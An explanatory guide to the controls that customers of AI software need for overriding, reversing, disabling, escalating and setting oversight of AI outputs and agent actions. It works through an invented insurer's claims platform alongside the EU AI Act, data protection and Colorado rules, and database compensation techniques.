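# Override, disable and escalation controls for customers of AI software

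## What controls a customer needs over AI software, and what the law asks for

Override, disable and escalation controls let an organisation that runs AI software correct what the software produces, undo what it has done, stop it, or bring in a person. The organisation (the customer) often buys the software ready-made from another company (the vendor). The vendor's design determines which controls exist, and the customer bears the consequences when one is missing. Some of this software consists of AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. A wrong sentence on a screen and a wrong payment need different remedies, so a single "off" switch is not enough.

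A customer needs five controls. Overriding replaces an AI output with a person's decision. Reversing undoes the effects an output or action has already had. Disabling a feature stops it from running; hiding it from users is not enough. Escalating passes a case from the software to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. Setting the oversight level determines how much a person must do before, during or after an AI action in a given use case.

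### Five controls in one claims department

The example throughout is an invented insurer that has bought a claims platform. The platform handles 1,000 claims a day and has three AI features. A summary writer condenses each claim file. A triage score recommends approving the claim, denying it or referring it to a specialist. An agent pays approved claims and writes to claimants.

An insurer's triage score recommends denying a claim for a burst pipe because the policy excludes slow leaks. The handler reads in the plumber's report that the pipe gave way overnight, and overrides the recommendation by approving the claim. Disabling the score would have removed its help on the other 999 claims that day, and there was nothing to reverse because no letter had gone out.

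Now suppose the agent has paid a claim twice and sent the claimant a letter saying to expect both payments. An override comes too late because no pending output is left to replace, so the insurer has to reverse what the agent did. It can put the claim record back exactly as it was, which is restoration. But the second payment is in someone else's bank account, and the claimant has read the letter. Nobody can exactly undo those effects, so the insurer needs compensation, which is a further action, such as a correction or a refund, that makes up for them.

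Customers need to be able to disable an AI feature when it makes too many errors to correct one by one. For example, after an update from the vendor, the summary writer might start leaving out the date of the loss. Disabling it makes more sense than having handlers correct a thousand summaries a day. Triage and payment can keep running while handlers read the files themselves as the fallback (whatever does the work when an AI feature is off). But disabling the summary writer doesn't correct decisions that handlers already made that morning using bad summaries. The insurer still has to find those decisions and reverse the wrong ones.

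AI software sometimes has to hand a case to a person even when its outputs are correct and its features are working. For example, a widow might answer an AI agent's letter to say that the policyholder died last week and that she does not know what to sign. An override cannot hand over her case, because it depends on a person already looking at it.

The oversight level determines whether a person reviews the agent's decisions. The insurer might let the agent pay claims under €500 without approval and require a handler's approval for larger ones. It cannot require approval for every claim, because checking all 1,000 at three minutes each would take 50 hours of work a day. Even the strictest level does not correct decisions by itself, so a handler who must approve each payment still needs a way to change the decision behind it.

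### Who holds the controls

Four parties can hold these controls. The model developer, which trained the AI model the product uses, can change or withdraw that model for every product that relies on it. The vendor can change a feature or switch it off for one customer or all customers. The customer's administrator can change settings for the whole insurer, if the vendor has built them. The individual user, here the claims handler, can act on the claim shown on the screen.

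ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines two useful terms. A "control point" is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a function or a physical switch. A "span of control" is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. The handler's span should be one claim, and the administrator's should be one feature. The span is too wide if a handler can switch off triage for the whole company, and too narrow if an administrator must telephone the vendor on a Friday evening to stop an agent from paying the wrong people.

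EU law uses broader categories. It calls the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name the "provider", and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". In the example, the vendor is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that a customer may become a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or builds its own agent for a high-risk purpose. An insurer that reworks the vendor's agent to gain better control over it should check that it has not taken on the vendor's duties.

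### What the provider must build: Article 14

The most specific legal text on these controls is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The article sets requirements for the system's design, so its obligations fall mainly on the provider. The wording below comes from the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reflects amendments up to 27 July 2026.

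Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, one vendor might build a hold on large payments into the agent, while another might write in the instructions that the customer's staff should check large payments. Either could count as an oversight measure under paragraph 3, but the second leaves work to the customer that a buyer who reads only the feature list will not notice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), divides the work similarly in a guide to the article. The deployer chooses the level of autonomy for its use case, and the provider builds the mechanisms that level requires.

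Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Its first three points concern understanding the system, including awareness of automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests without enough checking. Point (d) lets the overseer decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act doesn't define these three verbs, which in practice describe different actions.

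Disregarding an output means giving it no weight. The handler sees "deny", ignores it and decides from the file, and may still decide to deny. The software only has to let the handler continue.

Overriding an output requires more than disregarding it, because the person's decision has to replace the output everywhere it would have been used. If the handler types "approve" into a notes field while the agent continues to read the triage score, the handler has disregarded the score but the claimant still gets a denial letter.

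Reversing an output presupposes that it has already had effects, but the object of all three verbs in point (d) is "the output". This leaves it unclear whether a payment by an agent is an output or only something that follows from one. On the narrow reading, a vendor could satisfy point (d) by letting the insurer change "approve" to "deny" in the record without recovering the money. A customer that also wants the money back should not rely on the word "reverse" to get it.

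The phrase "in any particular situation" describes a choice about one case. A platform whose only control is a company-wide off switch does not offer that choice.

Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". AESIA treats this as a separate requirement from point (d), which concerns the system's output, so a system with a good override function still needs a stop function.

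The Act does not define "safe state" either. ISO/IEC define it as a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and they count uncertain states as unsafe. This is not a legal reading of Article 14, but it fits the insurer's problem. Suppose somebody presses stop after the agent has sent a payment but before it has marked the claim as paid. If the software shuts down immediately, the record shows an unpaid claim and the next handler pays it again. To halt safely, the agent would take no new claims, finish or undo the current one, and list anything it could not resolve.

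All of that takes longer than simply switching the system off, so it is slightly at odds with AESIA's advice that every system, whatever its level of autonomy, should have a mechanism for immediate deactivation. The agency also expects a business continuity plan, so that the process the system supported can recover. That plan covers future claims, but somebody still has to deal with the claim left half-finished when the system stopped.

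Point (e) also does not clearly give the customer a separate switch for each feature, because it refers to "the system". The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification may treat interconnected AI systems as a single system, according to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*. If the same view applied to Article 14, one button that stopped summaries, triage and payments together would arguably meet the requirement. An insurer that wanted to turn off only the summaries would need another way to get that control from the vendor.

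### What the customer must do: Article 26

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The first, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to use the system in accordance with its instructions, which obliges the customer to carry out the measures that a provider leaves to it under Article 14(3). The customer must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Authority is probably the easiest of these to get wrong. A handler who needs a manager's signature to depart from the triage score, but not to follow it, has little authority. Beyond that, the Act leaves the customer free to organise its own staff.

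The customer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk, as defined in the Act, even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, the customer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

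A customer may not have the control it needs to meet the duty to suspend. For the triage score, the insurer might only need to tell handlers to ignore it. An agent that pays claims overnight has no handler to instruct, so the insurer can suspend it only if somebody can switch it off.

Financial institutions that must follow EU financial services rules on their internal arrangements fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This exception mentions only monitoring, so on a plain reading the duty to suspend still applies to them.

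Customers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control those logs. This limit could exempt them from much of the duty when the software runs on the vendor's servers. AESIA would have the system record, for each case, both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. Without both records, nobody can later tell whether the person overrode the system or agreed with it. Customers must also tell people when a high-risk system of the kind discussed here makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty is separate from any right those people have to contest the result.

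### When these duties apply, and to whom

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the final adoption of the postponement in June 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products under Annex I. Systems already on the market may get a separate grace period, whose scope the amendment clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

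The larger doubt for the insurer is whether the duties will ever apply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe the insurance entry in Annex III, point 5(c), as covering risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. According to the law firm William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services*, the draft excludes software that only manages claims. On that reading, the claims platform is not high-risk, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to it.

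The platform's classification could change without any new code. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that classification depends mainly on the provider's intended purpose, which includes what the provider writes in its instructions and sales materials. If the vendor began to market the triage score as an aid to pricing health policies, the platform could become high-risk. The guidelines are also still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, though market surveillance authorities will probably use it as a benchmark. Until the platform is classified as high-risk, the insurer does best to treat Article 14 as a list of demands to put to the vendor, not as a set of rights it already holds.

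### Two voluntary texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risk. Manage 2.4 in the framework's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for people to know who is responsible for using those mechanisms. Manage 4.1 calls for plans for monitoring a deployed system to include "appeal and override".

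The companion Playbook from NIST explains superseding as bypassing, and it specifies what Article 14(4)(e) leaves open, which is that an organisation may bypass or deactivate a model, a component or the entire system. It suggests that organisations set the thresholds for bypassing or deactivation in advance, keep backup systems, preserve the evidence, and decide what requirements a component must meet before it goes back into use. It also advises working out the upstream and downstream effects. For instance, before switching off the summary writer, the insurer would want to know whether the triage score depends on the summaries.

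ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability, which software must meet before a person can oversee it. The system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The insurer's administrator needs to see whether the agent is idle, paused or halfway through a payment, and the agent needs to stop when instructed. ISO/IEC call a system "out of control" when it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. They name interrupted communication as one possible cause, which would block any stop command sent over the failed connection.

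The specification also says that transferring control from one controller to another has its own costs and uncertainties, and it calls for tests of whether control works. Unlike Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons, it accepts an "external agent" as the controller, so a vendor could meet both of the specification's conditions with a second program monitoring the first.

The AI Act is the only one of these texts that is law, and its high-risk duties will apply only to systems in the high-risk class, starting from the postponed dates. The AESIA guide has no legal force, and the ISO/IEC specification is voluntary. NIST also describes the Playbook's suggestions as voluntary and plans to update them once a revision of the framework is complete. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide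 in December 2025. A customer can write any of these measures into the purchase contract to bind its vendor sooner or to cover software outside the high-risk class.

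## Overriding or reversing a single recommendation or decision

Suppose the platform recommends denying the burst-pipe claim at 09:12, based on its triage score, and a handler who has read the plumber's report overrides the recommendation at 10:40. The handler can make the change in seconds, but whether it holds depends on what the platform stored at 09:12 and which other systems have used the recommendation since.

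### What the platform stores with a recommendation

The platform should store each recommendation under its own identifier, along with the inputs, model version, time and result, and add an entry whenever another system uses the result. AESIA's *Records guide* lists all of these among the usual contents of an AI system's records, including links from one record to another. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. For most systems, the article gives the purposes of the logs but doesn't specify the fields, so a customer that wants particular fields has to ask the vendor for them.

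The platform needs a copy of the inputs as they were at 09:12, because a link to the claim file would show the file's current contents. If the plumber's report had arrived at 10:00, anyone following the link later would conclude that the model had missed evidence it never received.

A version number alone may also not be enough. AESIA includes the configuration settings, which can matter as much as the model. For example, if the platform recommends denial for any score above 80 and an administrator lowers the limit to 60, it will recommend denying more claims even though the model is the same. If the vendor rents its model from a developer, the record should identify that model too, since the developer can change it while the vendor's version number stays the same.

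The list of later uses is easy to neglect because it depends on other systems recording that they used the decision. By 10:40 the letter system has drafted a denial, the finance system has cut the claim's reserve (the money set aside to pay it) to zero, and a fraud check has counted another denied claim against the claimant. A handler who cannot see this list may correct the decision and leave all three effects in place.

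### What the override record holds

The override needs a record of its own, which the platform adds beside the recommendation without erasing it. For the burst-pipe claim it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation corrected | T-20418, triage version 7.3 |
| Old value | Deny |
| New value | Approve |
| Person | Claims handler, by name and role |
| Time | Monday, 10:40 |
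| Reason code | Model misread evidence in the file |
| Explanation | Plumber's report: pipe gave way overnight |
| Status | Active |

The reason appears twice because a manager can count codes across thousands of claims, but a colleague handling a complaint needs the sentence about the plumber. The form should still be short. If departing from the score takes five minutes of typing and accepting it takes one click, the design favours acceptance.

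Reviewers should be able to enter a different value as well as accept or reject the original. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions, requires a reviewer with authority to "approve, modify, or override" a decision. An insurance claims handler, for example, might approve €3,000 of a €4,200 claim, accepting the burst pipe but not the new kitchen floor.

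Permission to override should follow the authority that staff already have over claims. A handler who may approve claims up to €5,000 could override the score on those claims, and a supervisor could override it on larger ones. Vendor support staff may need to read the record but have no reason to change a claim. The payment agent should not be able to write to the override field, because it could then approve and pay a claim without a person involved.

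It also helps to record why a handler agreed with the score. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes an August draft of the rules under the Colorado law. The draft presumed that a score had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the score and the outcome matched it. To rebut this presumption, a business might have needed evidence of independent judgment. Colorado has since revised and adopted the rules, but a record that contains only "deny" still doesn't show whether the handler read the file.

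### When the model scores the claim again

The platform will probably score the burst-pipe claim again, for example when an invoice arrives or the vendor releases a new version. If it stores the score and the decision in one field, a later "deny" overwrites the handler's "approve", and people may not notice until the claimant complains.

If a platform stores the model's score and the decision in separate fields, it can rescore a claim repeatedly without changing the handler's decision. The model writes only to the score field. Other systems read the decision field, which holds the override whenever one is active.

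But an override that stays in force regardless of new evidence causes the opposite error. Suppose that a week after the handler approves the claim, an investigator adds a photograph showing months of mould around the pipe. If the platform suppresses every later score, the insurer may pay without anyone considering the photograph.

A better rule depends on whether the evidence has changed, which the platform can check against the stored inputs. If a new model version recommends denial again from the same file, the override stands because a person has already considered that evidence. If the file contains something new, the override still stands, but the platform alerts the handler and holds any unpaid money until the handler confirms or withdraws the override. The alerts should be limited to changes relevant to the decision, or every change of address will send a settled claim back to a person.

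### Telling the systems that used the old output

Some systems look up the decision each time they need it, so they pick up an override without any message. Others keep a copy, such as the letter system, which copied "deny" when it drafted the letter and will keep it until the platform sends a correction.

The correction should include the recommendation's identifier, the old and new values and a sequence number, because messages can arrive twice or in the wrong order. Each receiving system should confirm that it has acted. The platform can then show the handler, for example, that finance has restored the reserve but the letter system has not replied. It is safer to also check the current decision immediately before sending a letter or payment. Otherwise, a handler may override a decision at 16:59 and the outdated letter may still go out in the 17:00 batch.

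Some effects are harder to find because another calculation has used the old output. The fraud check raised the claimant's risk score after the denial, so it has to recalculate that score, and anything that used the score may also need correcting. If the insurer also reported the denial to a claims database shared by several companies, someone has to send the database a correction.

If the agent pays as soon as it receives "approve", a handler's mistaken click will result in a payment. A ten-minute delay before the agent acts would give the handler time to withdraw the override, and few claimants would notice the wait.

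### Whether the correction becomes training data

The vendor may want to train the next version of the model on customers' overrides. There is good reason to allow this, because a model that misreads plumbers' reports will keep misreading them until somebody changes it. But an override is not always evidence that the model made a mistake.

The reason code and stored inputs let the vendor distinguish between different reasons for changing a "deny" to an approval. In the burst-pipe claim, the model had the plumber's report but misread it, so the claim is a useful training example. In another claim, the report arrived after the score, so "deny" may have been reasonable given the earlier file. In a third, the insurer paid a loyal customer as a favour although the policy excluded the loss. Training on all three as model errors would teach the model to approve claims without evidence or cover.

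A handler may accept a wrong score without reading the file, so the fact that nobody overrode a claim's score doesn't prove that the score was right. A vendor that treats every acceptance as a correct answer trains the model on its own mistakes. Someone should therefore review a sample of both overridden and accepted claims before either group enters the training data. The customer also has to decide whether its claimants' files may help train a model that the vendor sells to other insurers.

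Overrides are useful even if the vendor never trains on them. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to analyse the outcomes of the human reviews that people request. It treats regular changes to decisions as a possible sign of a fault in the system. The insurer could analyse handlers' overrides in the same way and would see a fault sooner, because it would not have to wait for complaints.

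### Reversing four days of output from a faulty version

Suppose the burst-pipe claim was an early sign of such a fault. The vendor released triage version 7.3 that Monday morning, and by Thursday evening the insurer had found that it mistook many sudden leaks for slow ones. Over those four days the version produced 4,000 outputs, and the insurer denied 480 of the claims they covered.

After stopping version 7.3, the insurer searches the records in this order:

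1. It selects every recommendation that carries version 7.3 and finds 4,000.
2. It keeps those where the current decision is "deny" and finds 480. The burst-pipe claim drops out because the handler's override is active.
3. It follows the links to the letter system. For 400 claims the denial letter has gone out, and for 80 it has not.

Searching by date would be less reliable. If the vendor had introduced version 7.3 gradually, with half the claims still going to version 7.2, the same four days would contain outputs from both, and a search by date would reopen sound decisions along with the suspect ones.

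The insurer should not change all 480 decisions to "approve", because some of those claims deserved denial. The fault puts the decisions in doubt but does not identify which are wrong. The other 3,520 outputs may also include errors, such as wrong approvals, so the insurer should check a sample before relying on them.

The 80 unsent denials are easy to cancel because nobody outside the company has acted on them. The insurer blocks the letters, marks the old recommendations as void, scores the claims again with version 7.2 and has handlers decide them. The assumption that nobody has acted needs checking, since a claimant may have seen the word "denied" in an online account before any letter was sent, and a claim like that belongs with the 400.

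Each of the 400 people who have received letters needs a new decision from a person who reads the file, and a letter that withdraws the original denial and explains what happens next. Changing a database field does not help them, and some may already have borrowed money for repairs or given up. If the new decision is to pay, the insurer should pay promptly and consider compensating the claimant for costs the delay caused. If the denial was right, the insurer should still tell the claimant that it has looked again, and allow a new period in which to object. The insurer keeps the original letter on file as evidence of what it told the claimant.

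At half an hour per claim, the 400 reviews would take 200 hours, or a 40-hour week for five handlers doing nothing else. The insurer can start with the people who cannot live in their homes. It should not wait for claimants to object, because those who trust the letter have no reason to object.

A mistake in a bulk change can also affect many claims at once, so a second person should examine the list and a few of the files before the change runs. The platform should give the operation one identifier so that the insurer can find and undo it if the search selected the wrong claims. The vendor should keep all 480 denials out of its training data until handlers have decided those claims again.

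### A bulk reversal in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, led to a much larger reversal. From 2016 an automated process compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with yearly figures from the tax office. In many cases it spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights, although a person's benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the process treated the benefits as overpaid.

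In November 2019 the Federal Court of Australia declared one of these debts unlawful. In May 2020 the government said it would refund the A$721 million that people had repaid on about 470,000 debts, and refunds began that July. The Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* in June 2021. According to the court, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

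The government could cancel the roughly A$1 billion it had claimed but not collected, much as the insurer can cancel its 80 unsent denials. It had to refund the money it had already collected. To find the cases, the government needed to know which debts were based wholly or partly on averaged income, just as the insurer needs the version number to find its own.

The first refunds came about eight months after the court's declaration and four years after the automated process began. Much of that delay came from the government's defence of the method, so the case is weak evidence of how fast an organisation can act once it accepts there is a fault. It does show that many people can pay wrong demands before anyone withdraws them.

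### The rights that make the function necessary

In several jurisdictions, people affected by automated decisions have rights that a company can honour only if it can change those decisions. The laws differ most in how much human involvement exempts a decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a company relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has warned that these safeguards cannot be token gestures. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the conditions under which Article 22 allows such decisions,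 so the grounds on which a company relies may change.

A denial by a handler who has read the file is not solely automated. But in the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, the insurer's triage score might qualify if handlers almost always follow it, even when a handler signs each denial.

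Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied in full since 5 February 2026 and are not retrospective (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026). Companies now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

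These duties apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and companies can misjudge that. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

The ICO's draft guidance almost specifies an override function. The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, see all the relevant data and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation should keep a record of the review. Spot checks by staff do not meet the requirement, because the right belongs to the person who asks. The organisation must act within one month, but can take two more for complex or multiple requests. If the 400 claimants were in the UK, their denials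 were solely automated and they all objected in the same week, the insurer would have about a month to complete its 200 hours of review.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements on automated decisions. Consumers can opt out, but in many cases a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. An override function can therefore spare the business from running a separate manual process for everyone who opts out. The rules do not list insurance claims, so they would not help the burst-pipe claimant.

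Colorado's law covers more of ordinary office work. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, which includes recommending an outcome, so it still covers the triage score when a claims handler is involved. It lists claims adjudication as a covered use. It excludes tools that only summarise information for human review, so the insurer's summary-writing tool is probably exempt.

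After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can ask for details the vendor has supplied, such as the system's name and version number. The person can also have wrong personal data corrected, but not scores or predictions. To change the result, the person needs "meaningful human review", which the law requires to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

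The law also helps with bulk reversals. Both vendor and customer must keep compliance records for at least three years, and the vendor's records must include version identifiers and change logs. The vendor must also notify each customer of material updates within a reasonable time.

A company may refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, but National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules adopted on 19 November require specific evidence for a refusal. Relevant factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. The August draft gave companies 45 days to complete a review, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026).

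The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, but enforcement may come later because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law. A court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

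An insurer may also be exempt. The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly treated insurers as compliant in their insurance business if an existing state law governed their use of algorithms and external consumer data. The official summary of the enacted version, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), still exempts specified entities to the extent they comply with other legal obligations. An insurer in Colorado should check the final exemption before building a review process around this law.

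The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) bars health insurers from basing a medical-necessity denial solely on an AI system's output. A clinician or another competent regulated professional must review the denial first, so the insurer needs a way to hold it until that person has decided.

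## Undoing actions an AI agent has already taken

An agent can affect several systems during a single task, including some outside the company, and overriding the agent does not undo those effects.

Suppose a plumber's invoice for €2,400 arrives and the insurer's agent matches it to the wrong claim. At 14:02 the agent adds a line to that claim's note saying the repair invoice has arrived and €2,400 is due. A handler trusts the note and approves the payment. At 14:05 the agent pays the claimant, and at 14:06 it sends an email confirming the payment. At 14:40 an adjuster, who assesses damage for the insurer, opens the same note and adds a paragraph about a cracked ceiling. Half an hour later the handler notices that the invoice belongs to someone else's claim.

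The note, the payment and the email each need a different fix, and the adjuster's paragraph makes the note harder to fix than it looks.

### When exact restoration is possible

Restoration is the best result the insurer can hope for. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already have permission to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

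The note can meet all three conditions if the platform keeps old versions, the agent has permission to edit notes, and claimants cannot read them. The payment meets the first condition, since the insurer knows exactly what it paid, but fails the second because the insurer cannot write to the claimant's bank account. The email fails the third because the claimant has read it, even if the insurer deletes its own copy.

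Waghmare and Sufi sort agent actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Meets the three conditions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
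| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

An action takes the class of its worst effect, so a tool that edits a file and also publishes it belongs in R4. The class can depend on how the agent uses the tool, because previewing an edit, unlike making it, changes nothing. Any tool the classifying software does not recognise counts as R4.

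A customer can sometimes move an action down to R1 by having the system save a copy first. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the action goes ahead; otherwise the action keeps its original class. This works for changes to a claim note but not for a payment, because a record of the old balance doesn't recover the money.

Under this scheme, the agent's edit to the note is R1. The payment is probably R3, because getting the money back depends on the claimant or a bank. It could be R2 if the claimant's own claim is certain to be worth more than €2,400, because the insurer could then deduct the payment from the settlement. The email is R4, even though the insurer can send a correction within minutes.

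Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, would classify two of these actions differently. They use four classes, with a sent email as an example of a compensable action and a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible one. They differ from Waghmare and Sufi on emails because they use a different test. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether anyone can take the information back, and nobody can. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a further step can leave things acceptable, which depends on what the email said. A correction and an apology may be enough for a claimant who expected €2,400, but not if the agent had sent the claimant another customer's medical report. The insurer would do better to classify emails by content than to give them all one label.

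Waghmare and Sufi also leave a gap by classifying a change that happens to trigger a notification according to whether someone can restore the changed record. If the platform automatically alerts claimants whenever a note changes, the edit could stay in R1 even though the claimant has heard about it. The insurer needs to know about such alerts before it relies on the R1 label.

The policy for R4 is also strict. If the agent may never take these actions autonomously, it needs a person's authorisation to write to claimants, which is half of what the insurer bought it to do. Waghmare and Sufi do not offer their classes as a replacement for judging severity. A compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so reversibility is only one consideration in choosing an oversight level.

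### Compensation and the database saga

When restoration is impossible, the insurer needs a method from databases called compensation. A database transaction is a set of changes that the database either completes or cancels as a whole. While a transaction runs, the database usually locks the records involved so that nobody else can use changes that might still be cancelled.

Locks become a problem when the work takes hours or days. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, gave the processing of insurance claims as one example. A claim that waited two days for a document would keep its records locked for two days. They proposed splitting such work into a "saga", a sequence of short transactions T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which releases its records when it finishes. The designer pairs each step Ti with a compensating transaction Ci. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Preferably,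 every step completes:

T1, T2, …, Tn

Otherwise the saga stops after some step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

A compensating transaction reverses the effect of the original step but does not necessarily restore the earlier data. Garcia-Molina and Salem explain this with airline seats. Say a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Another customer then books, making 42. If the saga fails, its compensating transaction should subtract one, leaving 41. Restoring the count to 40 would erase the other customer's booking.

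The drawback of releasing records early is that other people can use a result before the system compensates for it. In the insurer's case, the handler read the agent's wrong line and approved a payment because of it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* calls such later work "dependent transactions", because it reads data written by the transaction being undone. The paper's method is meant to keep the effects of dependent transactions while leaving the database consistent, even though the result may differ from what it would have been if the original action had never happened.

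Undoing the agent's mistaken edit should preserve the adjuster's later paragraph, which is true and useful, but not the handler's approval, which rested entirely on the mistake. Both came after the edit and involved reading the note, so those facts can't distinguish them, and somebody has to decide which later work still stands.

### Undoing a logged sequence in reverse order

A saga's designer knows the steps in advance. An agent chooses its next tool as it goes, so the software has to work out from a log what there is to undo. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built an add-on for existing agent software that does this:

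1. RAC records each tool call in a log with its inputs, and adds the result when the call finishes.
2. If a call fails, RAC tries again when the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
3. If both attempts fail, RAC uses the log to work out the order of the completed calls, and reverses it so that it undoes later calls before the ones they depend on.
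4. For each call, RAC finds the tool that compensates for it. The compensating tool for "book flight" is "cancel flight".
5. RAC fills in the inputs from the log. Cancelling the flight requires the confirmation number that the booking returned.
6. RAC runs the compensating tools in turn and gives the agent a summary. If a compensating tool fails, it reports the error to the user.

The pairs in step 4 can come from the developer who sets up the agent or from each tool's description. If neither supplies a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one. For payments, the insurer should ask the vendor for the pairs in writing, because a model that chooses the wrong compensating tool could make a second mistake while repairing the first.

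Undoing actions in reverse order protects steps that rely on earlier ones. If an agent created a payee record and then paid the payee, deleting the record first might leave no record to refer to when requesting the money back.

In the insurer's case, undoing the actions in reverse order means correcting the email, then requesting the money back, then fixing the note. But the correction would go out before anyone knew whether the bank could return the payment, so the claimant might need a second correction. A person would probably contact the bank first and then write one accurate email.

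RAC has three relevant limits. First, if it cannot find a compensating tool, it treats the original call as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as printing text to a screen, have no opposite, and raising an error for each would disrupt normal work. But if nobody had specified a remedy for emails, the rollback could finish and leave the claimant with the wrong message, so the insurer would want a list of the steps RAC skipped.

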